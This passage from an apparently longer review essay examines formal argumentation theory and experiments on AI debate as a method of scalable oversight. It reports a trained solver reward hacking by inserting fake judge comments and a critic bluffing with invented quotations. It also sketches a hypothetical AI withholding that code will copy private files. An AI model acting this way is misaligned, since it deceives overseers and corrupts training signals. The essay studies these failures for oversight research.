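The complete dialogues in the tuition fee trial also test Dung's theory. In each one, the system countered every objection and its final counterarguments went unanswered, so its position belonged to the grounded, preferred and stable extensions of the arguments used. An ideal reasoner who knew only these arguments would accept that position.

The two systems produced 181 such dialogues. The participant moved towards the system's position in 96 of them (53%), moved away in 67 (37%), and did not change in 18. Those who moved usually did so by less than one point. Winning by the rules of the framework was therefore a poor guide to whether the participant would be persuaded. Participants who were not persuaded may still have reasoned well, since a person who has thought about tuition fees for years knows arguments that the menu didn't include.

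Polberg and Hunter studied whether people see the attacks that the theory takes as given. They wrote two short dialogues about flu vaccines and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. At each of a dialogue's five stages, participants rated their agreement with each statement and said whether each new statement was a reason for or against the earlier ones. The researchers received 156 responses and kept the 80 that passed tests of language, attention and comprehension, 40 for each dialogue. These 80 responses came from 69 people, because 11 completed both dialogues.

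The first dialogue contained six statements. It opened with one speaker saying that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and the other replied that staff are often exposed to the virus, so shots would help them stay healthy. At this first stage, 18 of the 40 participants marked the reply as a reason against the opening claim, as the researchers intended, but another 18 marked it as a reason for the claim. The researchers attributed this to initial confusion about the task, and most participants later saw the reply as a reason against the claim.

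Participants still found the later stages difficult. At most half of them recognised all the intended attacks at any stage, and only 30% did at the last. Only seven of the 40 recognised them all at every stage, even though the test was lenient and let them add as many other links as they liked. They had little trouble seeing which statements were related, and most of their difficulty was in saying how the statements were related.

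These results matter for any judge who has to work out the structure of a debate from its text. Most participants missed at least one attack in an exchange of six statements, even though the statements were only a sentence or two long and the participants had passed a comprehension test. Having the debaters label their own attacks would spare the judge only part of this work. However, forty online workers with little reason to care about the result are a poor substitute for trained judges.

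The vaccine dialogues had an advantage over the tuition fee trial because some of their statements were plainly true or false. For example, one speaker claims that the vaccine works by causing flu, and the other corrects this. Polberg and Hunter found that giving people new and correct information did not necessarily change their beliefs. People also relied on their own knowledge, which they did not always disclose. The researchers concluded that degrees of belief describe people better than Dung's three options do, although they call the study exploratory and its results indicative.

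The findings of other experiments are mixed. In 2014, Federico Cerutti, Nava Tintarev and Nir Oren compared people's judgements of arguments in plain English with the formal results. The two agreed in most cases, and the exceptions seemed to come from what participants already knew about the subject. In work published in 2016, Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus tried to predict which arguments people would use in a discussion. Hadoux and colleagues cite this work and the vaccine study as evidence that formal semantics can be rather poor at predicting people's behaviour.

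The theory may do better when the topic is unfamiliar, because people then have less of their own knowledge to add. That would suit AI debate, which is meant for questions the judge knows little about. But such a judge is less likely to notice a missing objection.

### When a refuted objection still does damage

In Dung's theory, an argument recovers completely once another argument defeats its only attacker. In 2010, Iyad Rahwan and co-authors tested whether people's confidence in an argument recovers in the same way, and found that it can stay below its original level after the attacker's defeat.

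Hadoux and colleagues tried to build this into their system's model of the listener. For an argument with one believed attacker, the calculation is:

- belief after the attack = original belief × (1 − belief in the attacker);
- belief after the reply = belief after the attack + (1 − belief after the attack) × (1 − final belief in the attacker).

In one example, a listener believes an argument to degree 0.8, then hears an objection they believe to degree 0.6, which lowers their belief in the argument to 0.32. A reply they believe to degree 0.7 then lowers their belief in the objection to 0.426 and raises their belief in the original argument to 0.71.

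These numbers are assumptions, and the example does not follow the paper's definition, under which an objection regains strength only if every argument against it ends at 0.5 or below. The reply here is at 0.7, so the objection should stay at 0.18. Belief in the original argument would then be 0.88, higher than before anyone objected. The formula can therefore predict the opposite of the effect it was meant to capture, so evidence for lingering damage has to come from experiments with people.

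A listener whose confidence does not fully return after an objection is answered may still be reasoning well. Suppose the objection would be fatal with probability 0.6 if unanswered, and the answer is correct with probability 0.7. If the two are independent, the objection is still fatal with probability 0.18, and a careful listener should lower their confidence in the original argument from 0.8 to about 0.66. The worrying case is a judge who is sure that the answer is correct and still trusts the original argument less. To distinguish the two cases, an experiment has to record how strongly people believe both the answer and the argument it defends.

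If judges do react in the worrying way, a debater gains by raising objections it knows the opponent can refute. Suppose each refuted objection lowers the judge's confidence in the correct answer by a tenth of its current value. Five of them would lower it from 0.8 to 0.47, so the opponent could lose the debate despite refuting every objection. An honest debater could use the same tactic against a wrong answer, and would also have a sound objection to make. Whether judges would become less accurate overall depends on how much damage a refuted objection does compared with a sound one, which nobody has measured in these studies.

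The debate's format affects how well this tactic can work. A judge who goes by an overall impression of a long transcript can easily let old objections count. But if the debate follows a single line of argument and the judge rules only on the last claim, the result depends on any bad objection a debater raises, and that debater loses once the opponent refutes it. Earlier statements could then influence the result only by changing how the judge reads the last claim. The designer could reduce that risk by showing the claim to a second judge who has not seen the rest.

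## How well judges decide in AI debate experiments

Experimenters can score a judge only on questions whose answers they already know, so they run AI debates about stories, code, mathematics or established facts and count how often the judge chooses the right answer. That count alone doesn't show that the judge needed the debate, since the judge may have already known the answer or might have done just as well with simpler help.

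### What debate has to beat

Researchers compare debate with four simpler arrangements:

- Direct answering: the judge answers without help.
- Consultancy: one adviser argues for an answer that the experimenters assign, and in many versions the judge can ask questions.
- Open consultancy: one adviser argues for the answer it thinks is right.
- Double consultancy: two advisers argue for different answers without seeing each other's arguments.

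Consultancy imitates ordinary training, in which a person rates the output of a single model. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, judges did worse under consultancy than under debate in experiments where the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This baseline is easy to beat because a judge who always trusts the adviser scores only 50%, whereas in a debate someone always argues for the right answer. Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, is a harder baseline for debate to beat because a trusting judge is as accurate as the adviser.

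The choice of baseline can change the conclusion completely. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, hard multiple-choice questions from science and other academic fields. They kept only questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. These were the judges' average scores:

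| Help the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Debate appears to add thirty points to direct answering. But a judge who picked at random between the two proposed answers would score 50%, so cutting the options down to two could account for the whole gain. The judges did better when they read two separate arguments than when the advisers argued with each other. (The paper says that its interactive methods generally beat double consultancy. By its own averages, only the collaborative one does.)

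In the collaborative version, the advisers look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may change its answer. GPT-4o-mini accepted the answer they agreed on in 605 of 607 cases, so the advisers effectively made the decision. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are mostly honest, but a developer who needs AI debate cannot assume this.

### Hidden text and shared text

The early experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write the arguments and other people judge them. One or two turns of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

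Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the debaters read the text and showed the judge only the passages they quoted. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4 showed no advantage over consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that AI debaters raised model judges' accuracy from 48% without help to 76%, and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. Later that year, Arnesen and colleagues trained a model by self-play to win such debates and found that its judges became more accurate. Training a consultant to be persuasive did not improve judges' accuracy.

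A debater in these experiments can help the judge just by quoting the right sentence. But someone supervising a very capable AI system may have all the documents and still not understand them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this harder case in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate no longer reliably beat having the judge answer directly on these problems.

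*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps such a judge. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, where the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

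Their main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving every solution.

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points |
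| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points, not significant |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, mainly because consultancy improved. Where debate helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. This is the more valuable kind of improvement for training, since each false approval rewards the model for a bad answer.

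These results come from a less adversarial game than the one proposed in 2018. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and neither was trained to win. The wrong solutions were therefore mistakes by a model that was trying to be right, so the results are weak evidence of how a judge would cope with a deliberate lie.

### The gap in ability

The difference in ability between debaters and judge does not by itself explain the results in the table. Debate helped in the first row, where the debater solved 9 percentage points more problems than the judge, but not in the last, where the gap was 13 points.

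Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones was a better predictor of success. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at this than the judge was when the judge saw only the solution. In the other two, they were about equally good, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic's input.

The judges in those two pairings also checked less for themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised what the critic had said. The successful judges still checked in at least 78% of cases. Uninformative critics and passive judges always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the harm, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

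Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when judge and debaters were the same model. This fits the later result, because a critic is little help to a judge of equal ability, and a very weak judge may be unable to check the arguments it is given. Human judges are harder to classify as weak or strong, because they can lack the debaters' knowledge and still reason well about what the debaters tell them.

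### What the judge already knows

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares people and models as judges of the same debates. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. They relied on the model's existing knowledge and had no secret documents. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

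The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. Among those who judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The first result is weaker evidence than it appears. The debate group began well below 50%, and people who guessed the first time would tend to move back towards 50% if they guessed again. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about one time in eleven. The nine-point difference between the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups could also be due to chance.

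Two other groups, who judged a debate individually before discussing it, provide better evidence. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. The simple average of all three groups rose from 48% to 58%, and the total sample is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Debate therefore probably improves non-experts' accuracy on questions of this type by about ten points, though they are still wrong about four times in ten.

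Model judges had far less room to improve:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The paper's title is correct that most models did not benefit, but the larger ones still finished far more accurate than the people, probably because the facts were in their training data. For these questions, any of the first five models would be a better judge than a layperson. The table does not show how well models judge questions they cannot already answer, which are the ones that matter for oversight. Gemma, the least informed judge in the table, lost almost 25 points.

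The researchers also tried to create ignorance by instructing models to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. But the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the reasons were good enough. A judge that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction, so the results are poor evidence about how models revise beliefs of their own.

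Earlier results fit the prior-knowledge explanation. Khan and colleagues' model judges could not have known the hidden story, started near chance, and became much more accurate. But Elasky and colleagues' judges saw everything and still improved in three pairings, so debate can help without hidden information. In all the successful cases, at least one debater could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

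Combining several human verdicts helped a little more. When verdicts were pooled by confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had gained from reading. In panels of copies of one model, discussion could do harm. A judge that held the right answer against two others gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that held the wrong answer alone corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed.

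### How many turns, and whether the debaters are trained

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

Rebuttals became useful in an experiment where the critic had been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge, a smaller Gemini model that was not updated during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the baseline, Alice trained alone against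 the same judge. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

When Alice was trained with only the judge, she soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The baseline peaked at 72.6%, and a version that rewarded correct answers directly reached 77.3%. The two-point gain over the baseline is small, but the stability matters more because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

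Bob exploited the judge despite the debate format. In early runs, his criticisms grew longer until he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left him too little room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training will by default produce debaters who exploit the judge.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and putting his accusations in bold and capital letters. The judge often believed him. When the researchers gave Alice a turn to reply, the verdicts became more reliable, and her accuracy came close to its level with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

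These findings are compatible. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics rarely made up objections, and their errors were mostly failures to notice that a solution was wrong, which a proposer's reply cannot fix. Trained critics invent objections because their training rewards it, and a reply can correct these. Researchers who want to know how long a debate should be will therefore have to test debaters trained to win.

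### Wording, order and confidence

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to deliberate manipulation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four short detective stories, which the judges had not read. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, with three turns each. Both debaters had to keep to the story's facts, so they could select and interpret evidence but not invent it.

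For each story, the researchers wrote one plain debate and sixteen altered ones, in which one side's arguments used one of four techniques:

- Anchoring keeps returning to the facts from that side's own opening statement.
- Verbosity uses more words than necessary.
- Jargon dresses the case in professional-sounding terms.
- Fallacy builds the case on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.

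Each of 369 people judged a single debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the separate techniques ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was significant by itself. The underlying choices are more informative than the average:

| Version | Judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
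|---|---|---|
| Neither side altered | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker altered | 149 | 49.7% |

The figure of 8.6 is half the difference between the last two rows. Compared with the plain debates, the techniques helped the second speaker a great deal but not the first. The plain group is small, so its percentage is uncertain, but the effect may depend on who is already ahead, which a single average would not show.

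Three features of the design limit what we can conclude from the result. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so they tested only manipulations that had already shown some effect. The verbose versions also contained an extra supporting reason, and a judge who responds to an extra reason isn't necessarily making a mistake. Finally, the study had no consultancy group, so it shows that manipulation can work in a debate but not whether having an opponent reduces the effect. Judging whether debate fails as a safeguard, as the word "compromised" in the title suggests, would require that comparison.

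Debate had a more basic problem in the plain versions, where about 51% of judges named the right suspect, no better than chance. The task was designed to be hard, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had most often suspected. The debaters also disagreed only about what true facts meant, so the honest side had no false statements of fact to refute. In the debates about scientific developments, the dishonest side had to make false statements, which gave the honest side more to refute.

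Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They describe speaking order as balanced, but each story had only one order, with the honest side first in two stories and second in the other two. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across stories, so the apparent effect of order may be a difference in difficulty between stories. Swapping the speakers within each story would separate the two effects.

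However, earlier work by the team that compared people and models found that sequential debate could favour the second speaker, so the team had both sides speak simultaneously. Moving second also helped the honest debater in the MNIST experiment.

Results also conflict on whether confident judges are more reliable. In the debates about scientific developments, 61% of human verdicts were right overall, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In the detective stories, judges who chose one of the top two ratings on a seven-point confidence scale were right less than half the time. Discarding low-confidence verdicts could therefore improve a training signal on one kind of question but leave it unchanged or make it worse on another.

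People who said they were familiar with the technique used in their debate chose the side it favored as often as anyone else. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others did (48% against 63%). But they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

### What the listener models predicted

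AI debate experiments have tested only some of what argumentation researchers expect of listeners:

| Expectation from argumentation research | Evidence from AI debates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners judge by what they already believe as well as by what they hear | People who began less confident improved by about 4 points more than others, a difference that chance could explain. Most models instructed to hold a false belief kept it. | Tested, with weak results |
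| An unanswered attack defeats its target | A weakened AI judge believed invented criticisms, and became more reliable when the other side could reply. | Tested with models only |
| Listeners often misread how statements bear on one another | Some AI judges repeated a criticism without checking whether it was valid. | Related behaviour observed, not tested directly |
| An objection does lasting damage even after a refutation | None of these experiments measured it. | Plausible only |
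| Audiences that rank values differently reach different verdicts | The questions were about facts, so values should have mattered little. | Plausible only |

In the second row, the weakened judge often let Bob's unanswered attacks succeed even when he had made them up. This supports Dung's theory, but it is troubling because the judge should have rejected a criticism based on an invented quotation whether or not Alice had replied to it.

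The formal models explain much less about the effects of wording and order. In Dung's semantics, neither jargon nor speaking first can make any difference. A model with degrees of belief can represent a judge who finds a long argument more convincing by assigning that argument a higher number. But it doesn't predict this effect, so researchers would have to measure it first and then put it into the model. The extra reason in the verbose debates is an exception because it is a new argument, which any of these models can take into account.

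The effect of confident wording on judges remains largely untested. Bob used bold type and capitals with the weakened judge, but he also invented evidence, and nobody tested the two separately. Liu and colleagues varied jargon and length but not how certain a debater sounded.

The lasting damage from refuted objections would be easy to test with their method. An experimenter could take a plain debate and add only a false objection to the honest side's case and a decisive reply. Half the judges would read the original, and half would read the longer version and rate how far they believed the reply. If judges who fully accepted the reply still chose the honest side less often than those who read the original, that would be evidence of the damage. A third group would read the original with an irrelevant exchange of the same length added, to rule out distraction by the extra text.

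## Building oversight from formal argumentation

The judges in AI debate experiments read ordinary prose, and extra length or jargon could sway their verdicts. Argumentation researchers have suggested two alternatives. People and AI systems could investigate a question together instead of trying to win, or software could turn the arguments into a graph and calculate the verdict from it.

### Joint inquiry

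Modgil's case for inquiry, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, starts from Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's psychological theory that human reasoning evolved for communication. In this view, speakers produce arguments to persuade others, and listeners look for counterarguments to avoid being misled. If this is right, people who reason alone will mostly find support for what they already think, and they will reason better in groups, where others look for flaws.

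Modgil applied formal argumentation to AI alignment in 2017, a year before Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate. Some researchers wanted AI systems to learn human values by observing people and asking them questions. But observation can mislead because people do not always behave ethically, and questions may not help because people are often unsure what is right, especially when a new technology raises the issue. Modgil therefore wants people and AI systems to argue through ethical questions together. The AI system would contribute information and look further ahead, and the person would contribute values.

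Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, turn this into a research programme. They object that most formal work on dialogue deals with persuasion, which they consider clearly unsuitable for joint reasoning. In a persuasion dialogue, each side builds its own arguments and cannot attack them, whereas participants in an inquiry can build an argument together and attack arguments they made themselves. For example, if one participant knows that it snowed and another knows that snow closes the school, they can show together that the school is closed, which neither could show alone.

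To guide these dialogues, the three researchers would use argumentation schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. One template is for arguing that, in certain circumstances, an action will achieve a goal and so promote a value. It comes with sixteen critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are real and whether the action harms some other value. In one example, an AI assistant offers a user a week in Dubai or Miami. The user picks Miami and, when the assistant asks why, answers that Dubai has unethical labour practices, according to Amnesty International. The assistant can remember for later decisions that the user values ethical labour practices.

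Participants can also argue about how to rank values, although Bench-Capon's model took each audience's ranking as fixed. In another example, a user wants to ban abortion because all humans have a right to life, and the system raises a woman's right to choose. The user replies that the right to life comes first. When the system asks why, the user must justify that ranking before their position counts as established again. Such a justification is not an objection to either argument, so Dung's framework cannot represent it. In an extension that Modgil describes, a reason to prefer argument A to argument B attacks B's attack on A, but not B itself.

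Researchers want to prove that an inquiry establishes a claim exactly when the participants' pooled beliefs support it. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found few systems with such a proof. They name Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter's 2009 system as a notable exception. Its agents can challenge arguments and build them jointly in defeasible logic programming, a formal language for rules that may have exceptions. Nobody had yet proved a corresponding result for dialogues about preferences and values.

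### Inquiry with a dishonest participant

The proofs assume that participants are honest and make every move the protocol allows. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable because the participants share an aim. AI debate, however, is meant for cases where a developer does not know whether the AI system shares that aim.

Suppose a developer and an AI system investigate whether some code is safe to install. The system knows that the code will start copying private files next month, and it wants the developer to install it. It discusses everything the developer raises but never mentions the copying. The dialogue ends with the conclusion that the code is safe, although the participants' pooled knowledge supports the opposite conclusion.

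The theorem has two versions. In the version Modgil sets out, the result matches what follows from the participants' public statements. The code's safety does follow from those statements, so the theorem still holds, but it doesn't protect the developer. In the stronger version, the result matches what follows from the participants' combined private beliefs, which can fail if a participant withholds even one fact.

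Requiring participants to make every permitted move also takes a lot of work, because they may have to go through a whole tree of arguments instead of a single path.

A second AI system could look for omissions, but it needs an incentive to report them. Rewarding it for successful objections would bring back the contest that inquiry was meant to replace. The collaborative discussions that Jiang and colleagues tested offer little reassurance, because the judge accepted almost every answer the advisers agreed on, so two dishonest advisers could easily have fooled it.

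A system could also steer an inquiry through its choice of evidence. In the abortion example, the user asks for evidence about the positive and negative consequences of legalising or prohibiting abortion. The sample reply links only to studies showing that giving women the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries, and to articles discussing those findings. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say the system should explore the ethical options without persuading the user to adopt one. A protocol that checks whether each reply is a legal move cannot easily check whether the evidence was selected fairly.

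Inquiry makes more sense than debate when the user has the missing information. Only the traveller knows how much labour practices in Dubai matter to them, and an opponent is little help in finding out. A developer could use inquiry to work out what a user wants, and debate to check the factual claims an AI system makes along the way.

### Giving arguments a strength

The graph proposals keep the disagreement but change how it produces a verdict. Under Dung's semantics, an argument can only be in, out or undecided, whereas gradual semantics gives each argument a strength, usually between 0 and 1. Arguments can support as well as attack one another, and each has a base score, its strength before anyone responds to it.

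One widely used method is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It starts from the arguments that nobody has answered and works towards the main claim. For each argument, it first combines the strengths of the attackers into a single number:

a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

where v₁ to vₙ are the attackers' strengths, and a is 0 if there are none. It combines the supporters in the same way to get s. If the argument's base score is b, its final strength is

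- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers;
- b − b(a − s) if the attackers are stronger.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. A supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, has a strength of 0.85. An attacking argument, which points to a lack of precise historical records, has a strength of 0.70. If the claim starts at 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. (The paper gives 0.75, which the formula produces only if the claim starts at about 0.71.)

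Now suppose a historian answers the attacking argument by producing the records, and this reply has a strength of 0.9. The attacking argument's strength falls from 0.70 to 0.07, and the claim's strength rises to 0.89.

Unlike Dung's model, this method can handle cases where several weak pieces of evidence together outweigh a strong one. Three supporters with a strength of 0.4 each combine to 0.78, which outweighs a single attacker at 0.7.

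However, the formula treats a refutation like any other consideration. Suppose the claim is that a program never crashes, and someone finds an input that crashes it. This objection should have a strength of 1. But if there is also a supporting argument, with a strength of 0.85, that the program has passed many tests, the claim falls only from 0.5 to 0.425. It should fall to 0, and it does if the graph also shows the crash as an attack on the argument from testing. One extra arrow therefore determines whether the formula scores a false claim as refuted or merely doubtful. In the 2018 proposal, the crash alone would win the debate.

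### Argumentative language models

Freedman and colleagues built a system around this calculation. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and can also write arguments for and against those arguments. A language model then gives each argument a base score, without special training for the task. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if the result is above 0.5, a threshold the researchers did not tune.

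They tested four versions on claims adapted from three question sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, StrategyQA has questions that take several steps to answer, and MedQA comes from medical exams. For comparison, they had models answer directly, using two kinds of prompt, or reason step by step before answering. The argumentative systems were about as accurate as these simpler methods, so the case for using the graph depends on its other advantages.

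One advantage is that people can contest the result. Francesco Leofante and colleagues also recommended formal argumentation for this purpose in 2024. When a user objects to a chatbot's answer, the chatbot may change it, repeat it or make a new mistake. In the argumentative system, a user can correct a score or add an argument, and any change in the result is in a predictable direction. An extra supporting argument can never weaken the claim, though it has no effect if another supporting argument already has a strength of 1.

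The other advantage is that the graph accurately explains how the program reached its result, whereas a model's written reasoning may have little to do with its answer. But the graph doesn't explain the base scores, such as why the argument from missing records should get 0.70. A lack of records is at most a reason for doubt, not evidence that Spain allowed the books. If the claim starts at 0.5 and the model rates that argument 0.90 instead, the claim's strength falls to 0.475 and the system answers "false".

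For large graphs, Freedman and colleagues suggest using software to find the most influential arguments, so that a person needs to check only those. This could save the judge of an AI debate a lot of time, but it could also hide the worst mistakes, because an argument's influence depends on its score. If the model wrongly rates a decisive objection at 0.05, the objection will look unimportant and the person may never read it.

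### How well language models analyse arguments

A program can calculate a reliable verdict only if a model has correctly identified the arguments, the links between them and their strengths. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, tested eleven models on 46 tasks of this general kind, using 33 existing datasets. GPT-4.1 did best. These are the results when each prompt included four worked examples:

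| Skill | Example of a task | GPT-4.1 | Other ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments and their links | Does one statement attack or support another? | 0.597 | 0.308–0.527 |
| Assessing perspective | Is a statement for or against a proposal? | 0.664 | 0.316–0.620 |
| Assessing quality | Which of two arguments is better? | 0.477 | 0.311–0.422 |
| Analysing reasoning | Which fallacy does an argument contain? | 0.560 | 0.248–0.526 |
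| Writing arguments | Write a counterargument | 0.865 | 0.791–0.847 |

The first four rows use macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. The last row measures how similar in meaning a model's text is to a reference answer, so its scores are not comparable with the others. A text can resemble the reference and still be a poor argument. When three people rated 400 counterarguments from four of the open models, the best version averaged 3.5 out of 5 for opposing the original argument but only 2.7 for relevance. The paper's overall score for GPT-4.1 is 0.633 when averaged over all five rows, and 0.57 without the last.

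Quality assessment is the weakest skill and the closest to assigning base scores. It also improved least with model size. In some families, the larger model was barely better than the smaller one, or slightly worse. When GPT-4.1 was asked to think step by step, its quality score fell to 0.436 and its score for analysing reasoning fell to 0.465.

Some of the low scores matter less for AI debate. On one set of web discussions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 at marking where each argumentative passage begins and ends, and a model trained for the task scored 0.270. But the test counted a passage as correct only if it matched exactly, and AI debaters could mark the boundaries of their own arguments. They could not be trusted to rate their own arguments, since each would give itself the highest score.

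The benchmark probably underestimates current systems. GPT-4.1 was about a year old when the results appeared in April 2026, and Ajjour and colleagues did not test any newer model from the leading companies. Many of the tasks also require judgements on which people disagree, such as how reasonable an argument is, so a model can lose points by disagreeing with one group of annotators.

### Scoring debates with ArgRank

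Researchers in the AI safety community tried to automate the whole verdict. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, replaced the human judge with a program called ArgRank. It works as follows:

1. Each statement in the debate becomes a point in a graph.
2. A small language model compares every pair of statements and gives each link a number. A number near 0 means that one statement contradicts the other, 0.5 means that they are roughly neutral, and a number near 1 means support.
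3. PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, gives each statement a rating. A statement scores well if other highly rated statements support it.
4. Each side's score is the average rating of its statements, scaled so that the two scores add up to 1.

The team tested ArgRank on 35 short debates they had written with ChatGPT's help. ArgRank agreed with the majority verdict of three team members 54% of the time, close to chance. The team also translated the debates by hand into ASPIC+, the structured argumentation system, and checked which side's main argument belonged to the grounded extension. This method agreed with the human verdicts 80% of the time.

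The second figure is encouraging for formal argumentation, but it depended heavily on human judgment. When two arguments attacked each other, the person encoding the debate had to decide which was preferable. In the team's example, the BBC forecasts sunshine and CNN forecasts rain, and the dispute is unresolved until someone adds that the BBC is more trustworthy. Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences often come from outside the debate. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect one person's opinion matching those of three others. Both figures measure agreement with human opinion, which may be wrong. With 35 debates, either figure could also be off by about 15 points.

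ArgRank's weakness probably starts with the links. The team gave its language models 200 simple inferences, half valid and half fallacious. In one pair, both inferences used the rule that a dog barks whenever it detects an intruder. The valid one was that the dog did not bark, so it had not detected an intruder. The fallacious one was that the dog had not detected an intruder, so it did not bark, which doesn't follow because the dog might also bark at a cat. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of valid from fallacious inferences, the smallest model scored about 0.7 and the largest about 0.48.

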